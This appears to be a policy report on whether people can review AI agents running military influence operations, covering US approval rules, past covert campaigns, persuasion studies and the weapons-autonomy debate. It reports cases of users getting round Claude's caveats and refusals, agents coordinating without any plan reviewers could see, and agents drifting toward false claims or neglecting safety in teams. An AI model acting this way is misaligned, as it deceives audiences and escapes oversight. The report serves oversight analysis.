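There is a reasonable case for treating weapons more strictly, since a weapon can kill the wrong person within seconds and most posts do little harm. Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official, told The Intercept that he wouldn't be so concerned if American messages misled foreign soldiers about when and where a raid was coming. But the command's request extended beyond soldiers to models of "entire societies" on which planners could test their campaigns.

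### What applies instead

Several other rules do cover influence operations, or did until recently. Some control the software, others the campaign or the individual message.

| Rule | What it controls | Must a person review each message? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ethical Principles (2020) | How the department builds and uses AI | No |
| Approval chain for influence operations | Programmes, series of messages and single products | Largely yes for messages prepared in advance; unclear for an agent's replies |
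| Ban on propaganda within the United States | How the department spends its money | No |
| Ban on clandestine operations designed to influence Americans | The purpose of an operation | No |
| Notices and reports to Congress | Plans and programmes | No |
| National security AI framework (2024, rescinded in June 2026) | Prohibited and high-impact uses of AI | Not as a general rule |

Lessard's "Responsible AI framework" presumably means the Ethical Principles and the guidance built on them. The principles require appropriate judgment and care, and a way to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. A commander could plausibly satisfy both requirements by approving an agent's instructions, having staff read a sample of its posts and keeping an off switch, even though most of the posts would go out unread. The "decision-making" in Lessard's reply could then mean only the decision to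 start the agent.

### Who approves a message?

The approval chain comes closer to requiring review of each message. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2014 doctrine manual, *Military Information Support Operations* (MISO, the US military's term for its influence work), sets out who must approve what. Commanders must follow the manual unless they judge that exceptional circumstances justify departing from it. It leaves some details to a separate instruction, which may have changed since 2014.

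Approval starts with a *programme*, the basic plan for a campaign. It sets out the objectives, the foreign audiences, the themes to stress and avoid, the media, and whether the United States will admit to being the source. The defence secretary approves programmes that form part of a regional commander's wider plans, and the under secretary for policy approves those that commanders submit separately. Other government departments can comment first. Commanders can't begin an approved programme until they receive a separate order to execute it.

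Within a programme, staff write a *series*, a set of messages and actions with one objective and one audience. Their unit's commander reviews it first. It then goes up through the staff to whoever holds final authority, which the secretary can delegate to a regional commander or the commander of a combat unit.

A *product* is a single item, such as a poster, a radio spot or a video. Staff design the products in a series before submitting it for approval, so the approver can see what the audience will see. Staff may not start production until the series is approved.

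In peacetime, ambassadors can also restrict influence operations in the country where they serve, and each programme or plan sets out when the military needs their agreement.

This process suits small campaigns. In June and July 2012, a five-person army team and three marines planned and developed five radio messages in Guatemala. The messages told people on the coast that their government was working with the United States against drug smugglers. An approving officer could have listened to all five in one short sitting.

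If an AI agent had joined that campaign to answer listeners' comments online, the officer could still have approved the radio messages, but the agent's replies wouldn't have existed yet. On a strict reading of the manual, each reply is a product and needs approval before the agent posts it. A human would then check every reply, but the command would lose most of the speed it wants. On a looser reading, the officer approves the agent's instructions, its permitted topics and some sample replies, and everything the agent writes within those bounds counts as part of the series.

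The manual partly supports each reading. It requires approval before production begins and has no provision for software to approve anything. But it also calls for a rapid approval process and for commanders to delegate authority to "the lowest practical level". It lists face-to-face conversation as a way to deliver a message, and soldiers who talk to residents presumably don't submit each sentence in advance. However, a soldier can hold only a limited number of conversations in a day and can be held accountable for what was said in them.

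The manual predates software that could write its own replies, so it can't settle the question. But it tells planners to point out policy gaps when they want to use a new delivery method. If they follow that advice, the officials who approve the programme should at least know that it includes an AI agent.

### Messages that reach Americans

Two laws restrict military propaganda aimed at Americans. FindLaw's *10 U.S.C. § 2241a* bars the Defense Department from spending money for "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" unless another law specifically authorises it. 10 U.S.C. § 398 bars the department from paying for clandestine influence operations designed to affect American politics, policies or opinions, or media that American organisations produce for Americans.

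Neither law requires anyone to check a message before it goes out. Whether an operation breaks the second law depends on what it is "designed to influence", so an English post meant for readers in Kenya could reach a million Americans without breaking it.

That test is easier to apply to people than to software. Investigators can ask a staff sergeant who a post was for, but if an agent wrote it, they have to infer the intended audience from the agent's instructions. An agent told to find the most responsive English-speaking users might end up talking mostly to Americans, even though nobody designed it to. A lawyer could argue that the operation was still lawful, but that would be much harder once the staff knew what was happening and let the agent continue.

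### What Congress learns

When the US government tries to influence politics abroad and intends to hide its role, the law normally treats this as covert action, which the president must personally authorise. But in 2019 Congress affirmed that the defence secretary may conduct clandestine military operations in what it calls the information environment, even where there are no hostilities. It classed these operations as traditional military activities, which exempts them from the rules on covert action.

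Chesney (2019), in *Covert Military Information Operations and the New NDAA*, pointed out that these operations amounted to covert action, although Congress did not classify them that way and instead required quarterly reports on them. Congress already required notice within 48 hours for cyber operations, and Chesney thought it was probably a mistake not to require the same for particularly sensitive information operations.

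In December 2022, Congress began requiring the secretary to notify the defence committees within 48 hours after forces start carrying out a new influence plan approved by a combatant commander, or change the scope of an existing one. The notice covers the plan's objectives, audience, methods, staff, cost and expected duration. A yearly report lists every plan and its cost. A separate quarterly briefing covers military operations in cyberspace, including those for information operations.

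These rules give Congress far more information than it had in 2019, but the reporting is organized by plan. If an AI agent posted for six months, the committees might receive one notice near the start and one entry in the yearly report. The notice must describe the plan's "tactics, techniques, and procedures", so it should mention the agent if the plan is new. It is less clear what happens if a unit replaces its human writers with an agent partway through an existing plan. The audience and objectives would stay the same, and officials might conclude that the scope had not changed either.

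The notice also comes after the operation has begun. Members can object, ask questions or later withhold money, but they don't approve the plan. The notice doesn't have to state how many of the messages a person will read.

### The rescinded framework

In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security. It prohibited certain uses and set out concrete steps to protect rights, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. For uses it classed as high-impact, it called for testing, training and human oversight. It didn't generally require a person to approve each output, and an agency would first have had to decide whether an influence campaign counted as high-impact.

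The White House memorandum NSPM-11, which rescinded the framework, also set a September 3 deadline for a new policy on governing AI in national security systems. It is unclear whether officials have issued the policy. EPIC, an American privacy group, complains that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on protecting rights in practice.

NSPM-11 forbids national security agencies to develop or use American AI "to censor free speech", a ban that could apply to influence operations. Software built to "suppress dissenting arguments" seems to breach it. Special Operations Command could reply that drowning out an argument isn't censoring it, or that the ban protects only Americans. The command would have a decent chance of winning, because the memorandum doesn't define censorship and the surrounding passage is mostly about the rights of American citizens.

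### The Central Command accounts

The approval chain has already had to deal with online campaigns run by people, and its record is poor.

In August 2022, researchers at the analysis firm Graphika and Stanford University exposed a network of fake accounts on Twitter, Facebook and other platforms. According to The Intercept, US Central Command had secretly run the network to spread bogus news articles critical of Russia and Iran. Few people had paid attention to the accounts until then, and their exposure embarrassed the Pentagon.

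The following month, the Washington Post reported that Colin Kahl, then the under secretary for policy, had ordered commands to give a full account of their online influence operations. The under secretary approves stand-alone programmes and oversees influence policy, so he shouldn't need to ask what the commands are doing. The order suggests that the Pentagon's leaders had learned too little from approvals about what the commands did.

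### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

In June 2024, Reuters revealed a more harmful operation, in which the US military had used fake accounts during the pandemic to turn people in the Philippines against Sinovac, a Chinese vaccine. The military later spread similar messages in Central Asia and the Middle East. Posts called the vaccine fake, although the World Health Organization considered it safe and effective. The Pentagon feared that China would gain influence by supplying it.

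Jonathan Braga, the general who led special operations forces in the Pacific, pushed for the campaign, urging his superiors in Washington to fight back in the "information space". Reuters reported that at least six senior State Department officials responsible for the region objected, and that the Pentagon overrode them. It could do so because Mark Esper, then defence secretary, had signed a secret order in 2019 that let commanders bypass diplomats when running influence operations against China and Russia. The ambassador's check remained in the doctrine manual but no longer had much effect.

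Facebook also complained to the Pentagon about the fake accounts, but the campaign continued into the Biden administration, until the White House ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021.

Reuters reported that the Pentagon's later review faulted a contractor for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from, and found that military leaders had too little control over their contractors. The department withdrew the parts of Esper's order that let commanders bypass ambassadors, and restricted messages aimed at a country's general population. It is unclear whether those restrictions are still in force. Even if the contractor had hidden the accounts better, they would have done at least as much harm to people deciding whether to get vaccinated.

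Reviewing each message would probably not have prevented this, because a reviewer would have found that a post calling the vaccine fake matched the campaign's approved theme. Diplomats saw the problem and objected to the campaign itself. They had the information and competence that substantive oversight needs, but lacked the authority.

The laws about American audiences wouldn't have helped either, since Reuters found no evidence that the campaign targeted Americans. The 48-hour notice might have helped, because a description of the objective and the audience would have been enough to alarm a member of Congress. But the rule didn't exist until 2022, and the committees would have learned of the campaign only after it started.

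An AI agent could write something nobody had approved, a failure that these campaigns mostly avoided. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned The Intercept that outsiders can easily compromise and divert agents, so a campaign might produce material its planners never intended. Reviewing messages helps guard against that risk, but it does much less when the plan itself is bad and the software carries it out as instructed.

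### Is there any newer policy?

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a policy specifically on generative AI in influence operations. The closest guidance is a July 2026 memo for public affairs staff, who inform the public openly and work separately from influence units. EIN Presswire's *National Guard Bureau publishes AI guidance for public affairs operations* reports that under the memo, these staff may use AI but remain responsible for the accuracy, authenticity and appropriateness of what they release.

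The Pentagon has stricter rules for software development. Since September 8, 2026, its development teams have had to treat code written by AI as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security, and teams must record which models they used.

The department is therefore willing to require human approval of individual outputs when it thinks they matter enough. A similar rule for influence work could require a person to approve any AI-written message about medicine, elections or violence, and units to log which model wrote each post. Delays would matter more than they do under the software rule, because replies to rumours are often more urgent than changes to a program.

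Soldiers are already testing simpler tools. One, called Ghost Machine, takes minutes to translate a script and produce a recording that sounds like a native speaker. Deppen, an army captain, writes that this work used to require linguists and recording equipment. A person still decides what to say, but without a linguist, the soldier who approves the recording may not understand it and could unknowingly approve a mistranslated warning to stay indoors.

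Special Operations Command's description of its AI fits this kind of tool. National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use* quotes Melissa Johnson, an acquisition official there, who said in 2026 that the command uses AI "not to replace operator judgment" but to enhance it. Her statement is harder to reconcile with the 2025 request, which sought agents because people were too slow.

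The command's supporters have a serious argument for going further. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation told The Intercept that China and Russia already run large-scale influence campaigns with AI, and that countering them probably requires AI on a similar scale. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, doubts that using AI this way would work. Brooking thinks Russia's automated campaigns aren't very good, and says AI tends to make such efforts "stupider, not more effective". If Brooking is right, the Pentagon would stop reviewing individual messages and gain little from doing so.

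### Britain and NATO

Britain's JSP 936 would apply to an influence agent because, unlike Directive 3000.09, it isn't limited to weapons. A campaign about vaccines ought to get a high ethical risk rating, which would send it to a senior civil servant or a minister. But the unit running it could comply without anyone reading each post, by recording that people are involved only at the planning stage.

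NATO's principles would apply to such an agent too, but they don't require anyone to read its posts either. Neither Britain nor NATO appears to have published rules on messages that AI writes for influence operations.

Allied rules might not apply to American influence operations. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, these usually go through American approval even when the US forces belong to a multinational command. A British general could therefore command a coalition whose American members run an AI agent that no British official has approved.

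## Can people review an influence operation run by AI agents?

Suppose a campaign against drug smuggling, like the one in Guatemala, used AI agents to chat online with people on the coast, and the agents sent 4,000 messages a day instead of five in two months. An officer could still approve the plan, but whether people could review the messages would depend on when they saw them and how many they could read.

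### Where could a reviewer step in?

An influence operation has roughly six stages, which overlap once it is running.

| Stage | What a reviewer would see | What could go wrong | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering material | Sources and a summary of them | The summary misreads local opinion | Yes, nothing has gone out |
| Choosing audiences | Descriptions of groups and their size | A group includes the country's own citizens | Yes, until the first message |
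| Drafting | Texts, images and the evidence for their claims | False claims, mistranslations, themes nobody approved | Yes, until someone posts them |
| Timing and posting | A schedule and a list of accounts | A post appears just after a killing and inflames the reaction | Partly, because deleting a post doesn't reach people who read or copied it |
| Replying | Conversations, often already over | Invented facts, threats, quarrels that escalate | Hardly |
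| Measuring and adapting | Charts and revised instructions | The agent drifts from the approved aim | Staff can restore the old instructions but not recall what went out under the new ones |

The early stages are the easiest to review. The documents are short, nobody outside the unit has seen them, and a reviewer who needs another day can usually take one. But reading only the AI's summary isn't enough to catch its errors. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser, warned The Intercept that staff trying to understand a little-studied country may rely on an AI that tells them what they want to hear. A reviewer who could read the language and opened ten of the summary's sources would have some chance of noticing if the AI had done this.

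Escalation is mostly a risk when agents reply. The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense* warns that when AI reacts to AI, the time left for diplomacy could shrink from hours to milliseconds. The column is about military command and frontline skirmishes, but the same could happen in an online argument. If two countries' agents traded accusations about a border incident, they could exchange hundreds of messages before a duty officer read the first one.

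Drift is harder to spot because it can happen slowly. Suppose staff tell the coastal agents to get more people to reply to their posts. The agents might find that accusing particular villages of helping smugglers draws more replies than publishing a phone number for tips. Within three weeks, a campaign to encourage tips could be setting villages against each other, even though no single day's change was large enough for a reviewer to object. To catch this, the reviewer would have to compare the latest messages with the approved plan instead of with yesterday's messages.

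### The CSIS proposal

The most direct public case for using agents this way is Yayboke's *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He argues that the United States pays too much attention to the content of its messages and too little to who receives them and when.

In his proposal, agents would map the websites and accounts that matter in a foreign country, evaluate one another's work, and suggest sources for people to validate. Other agents would collect and sort what those sources publish, summarise it for commanders, and flag sudden changes. They would also suggest when and where to release a message, and could write it.

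Yayboke proposes four guardrails. The United States should not use these tools on its own population, and their content should never encourage, condone or excuse harm to civilians. Agents should simulate thousands of possible outcomes beforehand, and people should have "multiple points of control in the loop".

The last guardrail matters most for review, but it is the least specific. Yayboke clearly gives people a role when agents propose sources, which is also where review takes the least work. He doesn't say where the other control points would be, what share of messages a person would read, or how many staff this would take. If people approved the sources, the audience and the launch, the operation would have three control points even if nobody read any replies.

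The rule about civilian harm would exclude some terrible messages, but it would miss a false claim that a clinic has closed, which could hurt people without condoning harm. Simulation might catch some of these mistakes, and researchers are building better tools for it. *IO Factory* (2026), for example, is a simulator that records what each stage of a campaign did and which posts reached whom, although the public in it is still simulated.

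Yayboke is also chief operating officer of a company called FilterLabs.AI, so he may have a commercial interest in the subject.

### How many messages can people read?

For example, if an influence operation sent 4,000 messages a day and a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, reviewing a day's messages would take about 33 hours. That would require five reviewers, each reading for seven and a half hours a day. An operation that sent 40,000 messages a day would need about 45.

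Either team is affordable for a large military, so cost alone doesn't rule out reading everything. The 30-second review time is a weaker assumption. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models wrote an average of 294 words per reply. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need about 74 seconds just to read one reply. Reading 4,000 would take 11 reviewers a total of 82 hours, without checking any facts. The models also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. At two minutes per claim, checking a single conversation would take more than an hour.

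Messages also don't arrive evenly. If half of the 4,000 came during three hours in the evening, six reviewers would have to work at once to keep up, even at 30 seconds per message. All six would need to know the local language.

A unit might therefore read only a sample. Suppose 0.5% of the messages are bad, which is 20 a day, and a reviewer reads 80 messages chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad message is

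1 − (1 − 0.005)⁸⁰ ≈ 33%

Reviewers miss things, particularly when nearly every message is fine. If this one recognises 70% of the bad messages in front of them, the chance of finding at least one falls to

1 − (1 − 0.005 × 0.7)⁸⁰ ≈ 24%

On about three days out of four, the reviewer would report that everything looked fine.

Sampling does better over a longer period. After ten days the reviewer would have a 94% chance of having found at least one, but by then the agents would have sent about 200 bad messages. With a larger sample of 850 messages a day, roughly seven hours' reading for one person, the reviewer would have about a 95% chance of finding a bad one on the first day. The sample wouldn't have to grow with the operation, because 850 messages reveal a 0.5% error rate about as well among 40,000 as among 4,000.

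Reviewing a random sample is therefore a reasonable way to learn that an agent has a problem, but it does little to protect the people who receive the agent's messages. A reviewer who read 850 messages would find only about three of the day's 20 bad ones, probably after they had gone out.

The calculation also assumes that a reviewer can judge each message by itself. A reviewer cannot judge a reply such as "yes, that's right, you should stop taking it" without reading the rest of the conversation. Suppose the 4,000 messages belong to 400 conversations of ten messages each, and all 20 bad ones are in two of those conversations. A reviewer who reads eight whole conversations still reads 80 messages, but has only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the bad ones.

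### Why approved themes and templates don't cover replies

Military approval works best on text written in advance. For the coastal campaign, an officer could approve the theme "reporting smugglers keeps your family safe" and a template for the first message. A fisherman might then reply that smugglers shot his neighbour for talking to the police, and ask whether the navy will protect him if he calls. The template doesn't cover this. If the agent promises protection that the navy can't give, the promise may get him killed, and the message would still fit the approved theme.

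The unit could limit the agent to a list of approved answers, but that would remove much of the reason for using one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Some participants discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models, and others read a fixed 200-word message that a model had written. Conversation changed opinions 41% more than the fixed message with one model and 52% more with another. An approving officer therefore can't read the most persuasive part of such a campaign, the conversations, beforehand.

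Having an officer approve the agent's instructions would help, but harmless instructions can still produce false replies. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight persuasion strategies and found that the most effective was to have the model give people facts and evidence. An officer would probably consider that strategy the safest. Yet when one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o used it, only 62% of the model's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies.

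The researchers also tested a form of adaptation in which open models drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made the conversations more persuasive by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had asked for falsehoods. When the researchers did tell a model to make things up, it didn't become significantly more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly. An agent that keeps using whatever persuades people could become less truthful in the same way, even while its instructions stayed as the officer approved them.

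Staff also can't count on the audience to complain about false claims. In the 2026 experiments, whether people felt that a persuader had lied to them was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were wrong.

### What would review cost, and what is at stake?

A unit could hold every reply until a person approved it. The objection is that the agent would lose its advantage. The 2026 experiments are the best evidence on that point, although they were designed to test whether AI could out-persuade experts. Hackenburg and colleagues ran 18,978 conversations on British policy issues and a charity appeal, with AI models competing against ordinary people, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000, but the AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points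 more than they did.

The researchers then limited the AI to messages of about 55 words and made it wait about 92 seconds before each one, which was close to the debaters' own length and pace. Its advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching disappeared.

A human reviewer would add at least a similar delay. But the experiment changed length and speed together, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from waiting. If most of it came from shorter replies, the agents could keep their long replies and most of their advantage, though reviewers would have more to read. Even the restricted AI did as well as some of the best debaters in the world. A unit that reviewed every reply would lose scale and some persuasive power, but it would still have a very capable persuader that never got tired, and it wouldn't necessarily lose the ability to compete.

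The harm unreviewed replies could do depends partly on how long their effects last. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's average effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 over five to ten months, while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A single conversation about trade policy probably doesn't do much lasting damage, but one about whether to take a medicine or join a protest can, because the person may act the same day.

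AI can also persuade people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models talk to British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The two experiments had 14,779 participants in total, and a comparison group chatted about something neutral. The petition conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

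The researchers found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it won. Someone who reviews a campaign by watching a chart of local opinion could therefore miss its effect on what people do. The chart could stay flat while the agents persuaded people who already hated the smugglers to act against them. A commander who had approved a campaign to change minds might learn of this only after someone had acted, for example by burning a boat.

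All these participants were paid to take part, and the actions required little of them. The median conversation in the 2026 persuasion contests lasted 14 minutes, and few people would talk to a stranger online for that long. A real campaign would probably have a much smaller effect on each person, though agents could try to persuade many more people.

### Operations that AI models have already helped to run

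AI companies have caught customers using their models for influence operations with very different amounts of human involvement. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably from China, whose members asked ChatGPT in Chinese to write social media posts in which they posed as Americans. People still requested the content, so they could have read it before it was posted.

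Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operation that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude wrote comments and decided whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts.

A reviewer who read only drafts would have missed much of this, because a "like" has no text to check and a decision to ignore a post leaves nothing on the platform. The reviewer would have needed a record of the agents' choices and the reasons for them.

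The operation aimed for long-term engagement rather than virality, and none of its posts went viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that the usual scale for rating influence operations has limits when a campaign doesn't need wide exposure. A low rating on that scale is therefore weak evidence that such a campaign did no harm.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine more influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One person in rural Bangladesh ran a fake-news operation using a program that requested stories from Claude in fixed batches. The operation produced at least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines. Once set up, it needed very little human attention, and another script could schedule videos on YouTube a month ahead.

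When videos wait in a queue like that for a month, reviewers have plenty of time to watch them. But if staff switch off the agent and forget the queue, the videos keep appearing.

The most revealing case involved people linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Their operation had more formal review than most, with correctors, managers and a committee that approved content. They also shared an AI agent whose stored instructions let it keep producing material without a person directing each session. The group had the agent study about 8,400 posts by a real activist, then hold live political conversations with his contacts while posing as him. Anthropic doesn't report whether the committee saw those replies before they went out. A committee is suited to reviewing articles and videos, but would struggle to keep up with a live chat.

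In another case, the main difficulty was volume. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. On one day in September 2025, the sites carried almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region. Someone reading a single article would have seen only a slanted story and would have had to compare several to detect the operation.

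These operators wanted to deceive, and a military unit with lawyers and inspectors should do better. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases and can't see what happens to content after it leaves its service. Most of what it found drew little or no real engagement. Still, the cases show that a very small staff can already hand a model the drafting, the replies and the small decisions about what accounts do.

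### Teams of agents

Special Operations Command's request mentioned systems in which several agents have specialised roles. Dividing the work among agents adds two problems that reviewers won't solve by reading individual messages.

Agents can coordinate without a plan that people could review. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network of 50 agents. Ten of them promoted a political candidate and 40 played ordinary users. Nobody told the ten how to work together. When they knew only their goal, 82% of their re-shares were of one another's posts. The share rose to 96% when the researchers also told them who their teammates were. It was about the same, 94%, when the agents could discuss strategy and vote on it.

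An officer who approved the goal and the list of accounts would have found no coordination plan in the file, and each re-share would have looked ordinary. The researchers ran each version only three times, with a simulated audience, so the exact figures may not hold on a real network. But a reviewer would probably need to look at how the accounts behave together as well as what each one posts.

Each agent may also leave safety to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't meet both targets, so the agents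 had to choose between them.

Teams of agents made worse choices than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for two weaker ones.

In another task, closer to influence work, the agents had to build a program that recommends news articles. It had to attract as many views as possible while keeping misinformation to 5% of its recommendations, and most of the popular articles were false. Teams again did worse on safety, by 12 to 17 points for four of the models. But Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest here, at 3 points. A commander therefore couldn't assume that a team that behaved well in one campaign would behave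 well in the next.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group assumes a problem is someone else's. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, to notice that it harmed patients, and to try to fix it. Those three behaviours statistically explained 84% of the gap. The link was weaker for the news program, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

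The researchers then tried to fix the teams. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable fix combined written safety requirements with one agent that was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it.

This is a problem for proposals such as Yayboke's, in which agents check each other. Human reviewers may have the same problem. Suppose one officer reviews drafts, another reviews audiences and a third reviews timing. The draft is an accurate report of a raid, the audience is the ethnic group that the raiders came from, and the post is due on the day of the victims' funerals. Each officer could reasonably approve their part, but the combination could start a riot. Someone needs to see the whole campaign and have the authority to stop it.

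The study tested only Claude models and included no human reviewers or real influence campaign. How well its remedy would work in a military unit is unknown, though testing it there would take fairly few resources.

### Could agents keep better records than people?

Defenders of agents can point out that the human record is poor. In 2022 the Pentagon's policy chief had to order commands to account for their online activities. A human team leaves behind emails, spreadsheets and whatever its members remember. An agent could record every message and the account that received it, the source of each claim, and the instructions the agent was following. A second model could also read all 4,000 messages more closely than five tired people could.

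The Cipher Brief's columnist wants the Pentagon to require software that logs why it chose one action over another, and to reject vendors whose tools it can't easily audit. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a brief survey for a Defense Department information centre, Friar and Payne (2025) note that agents may work faster than people "could monitor", and relay a recommendation for complete audits that trace each action to whoever took it.

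Good logs make some kinds of review possible. Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read every agent's full transcript and mark where the agent had noticed a harm and then ignored it or explained it away. Few organisations could examine their human staff so closely. Orlando and colleagues could also read the reasons their agents gave. One agent wanted to re-share a post because several teammates had already engaged with it. This helps explain how the coordination arose, but a reviewer who read only that line would have had no cause for alarm.

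Logs are less useful when the person in charge is the problem. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, linked to Russian state media, Claude flagged claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. In another case, in the Central African Republic, Claude refused to name real people as militants, and the user switched to anonymous sources. A log would record how these users overrode or got around Claude's checks, but someone outside the campaign would have to read it. Even a perfect log of the Pentagon's campaign against Chinese vaccines would mostly have shown staff following the approved theme.

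Replacing people with agents also removes people who might object. A linguist who thinks a message is false can refuse to write it, complain to the inspector general or warn the embassy. Twenty agents that run on one model are also likely to miss the same problems, whereas 20 linguists will notice different ones. Human staff provide some protection, but it is unreliable because teams often fail to object, as apparently happened in the vaccine campaign.

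A complete log is most useful after a mistake. If an agent had told 600 people that a safe medicine was poisonous, staff could find all those conversations within minutes and send each person a correction. A human team might never know whom it had misled. But in a secret campaign, 600 corrections from accounts posing as neighbours could expose the whole operation, so commanders would have a strong reason not to send them.

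## Can limits set in advance replace review of each action?

Officers who can't read every message an influence agent sends can still decide, before it runs, whom it may contact, on what subjects, how often, and when it must stop. Commanders already rely on advance limits like these for weapons, such as the loitering munition restricted to a marked area and a one-hour limit. People disagree about whether good limits are enough or whether someone must also judge each action.

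### The case for judging in advance

Commanders have long used weapons they can't call back, such as artillery shells, and few people think an officer who fires a shell has given up control of it. Horowitz explains that the US government opposes the phrase "meaningful human control" partly because many existing weapons would not meet that standard.

On this view, people should exercise judgment when they authorise force, by deciding whether it is justified at all. Horowitz's example is the Phalanx gun, which US ships have recently used against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. A commander authorises its use and an operator switches it to automatic mode, so two people have exercised judgment before the gun picks a target. Horowitz applies the same reasoning to a future uncrewed aircraft sent to hunt enemy bombers. Its software would have passed the Pentagon's tests, and the commander who authorised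 the mission would be responsible for the missiles it fired.

Judgments made early can also be better, because a planning staff may have hours, several sources of intelligence and a lawyer, while an operator may have ten seconds and a coloured box on a screen. DiNapoli complains that talk of the "loop" ignores this earlier work and encourages policymakers to "slap a human in" instead. DiNapoli still wants meaningful human control over targeting, but would establish it by different means at different stages.

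Supporters add two practical arguments. Horowitz expects that US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. If a weapon needed a person's approval for every attack, an enemy could stop it from attacking by jamming its radio link. The second argument concerns speed. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of North American air defence, told senators that the military had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop to operate "at the speed of relevance". People would still make the decisions that ethics required them to make.

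### The case against

The main objection, set out by SIPRI and the Red Cross, is that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know or choose the specific target, because something in the surroundings triggers the weapon. A gunner who shells a bridge has judged an attack on that bridge, but a commander who sends a munition to find and attack a certain model of launcher has approved only a description. That description could fit a launcher in an empty field or one parked next to a clinic. The law of war requires attackers to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. The answer could differ for each launcher, and if the commander didn't know about the clinic, nobody weighed the harm to the people in it.

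Some senior military figures have shared this concern. DiNapoli quotes Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal, on the expectation that "the human at the end of the delivery chain makes the last assessment". Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a person out of the loop if they give only the initial order.

Circumstances can also change while the munition searches. The launcher's crew might surrender, or a bus might break down beside them. The Lieber Institute article describes a destroyer launching a loitering munition at a suspected hostile vessel. AI tracks the vessel and any small boats nearby, but an operator still has to authorise the attack. Without that step, the safety of a fishing boat that wandered into the area would depend on the software.

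A third objection is about blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had little control over an automated system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC People, an ethnography organisation, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

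A commander who launched the munition without knowing that it confused crane lorries with launchers could be blamed in this way, since the company and the programme office could both cite the commander's signature. But an officer who approved a target every 20 seconds would be just as open to blame, so adding a reviewer to a fast system may only add another person to blame. Elish's idea therefore counts against nominal oversight, whether it takes the form of limits set in advance or review of each action.

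### How predictable is the system within its limits?

A commander who sets limits in advance is in effect approving everything the system might do within them. Reviewing each action adds little if the commander would have approved them all, but the advance approval doesn't really cover actions that would have horrified the commander. Whether limits can replace review therefore depends on how well people can predict what the system will do within them.

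A weapon's predictability depends on its surroundings as well as its software. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to use autonomous weapons without reducing accountability. Boulanin and colleagues (2020) are far more worried about these weapons, but they also consider the surroundings in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report by SIPRI and the Red Cross. They propose reducing unpredictability, or compensating for it, through controls on the weapon (such as its types of target), controls on the environment where forces use it, and human supervision. A commander who can't make a weapon more predictable can still use it where there are fewer surprises, or have someone watch it.

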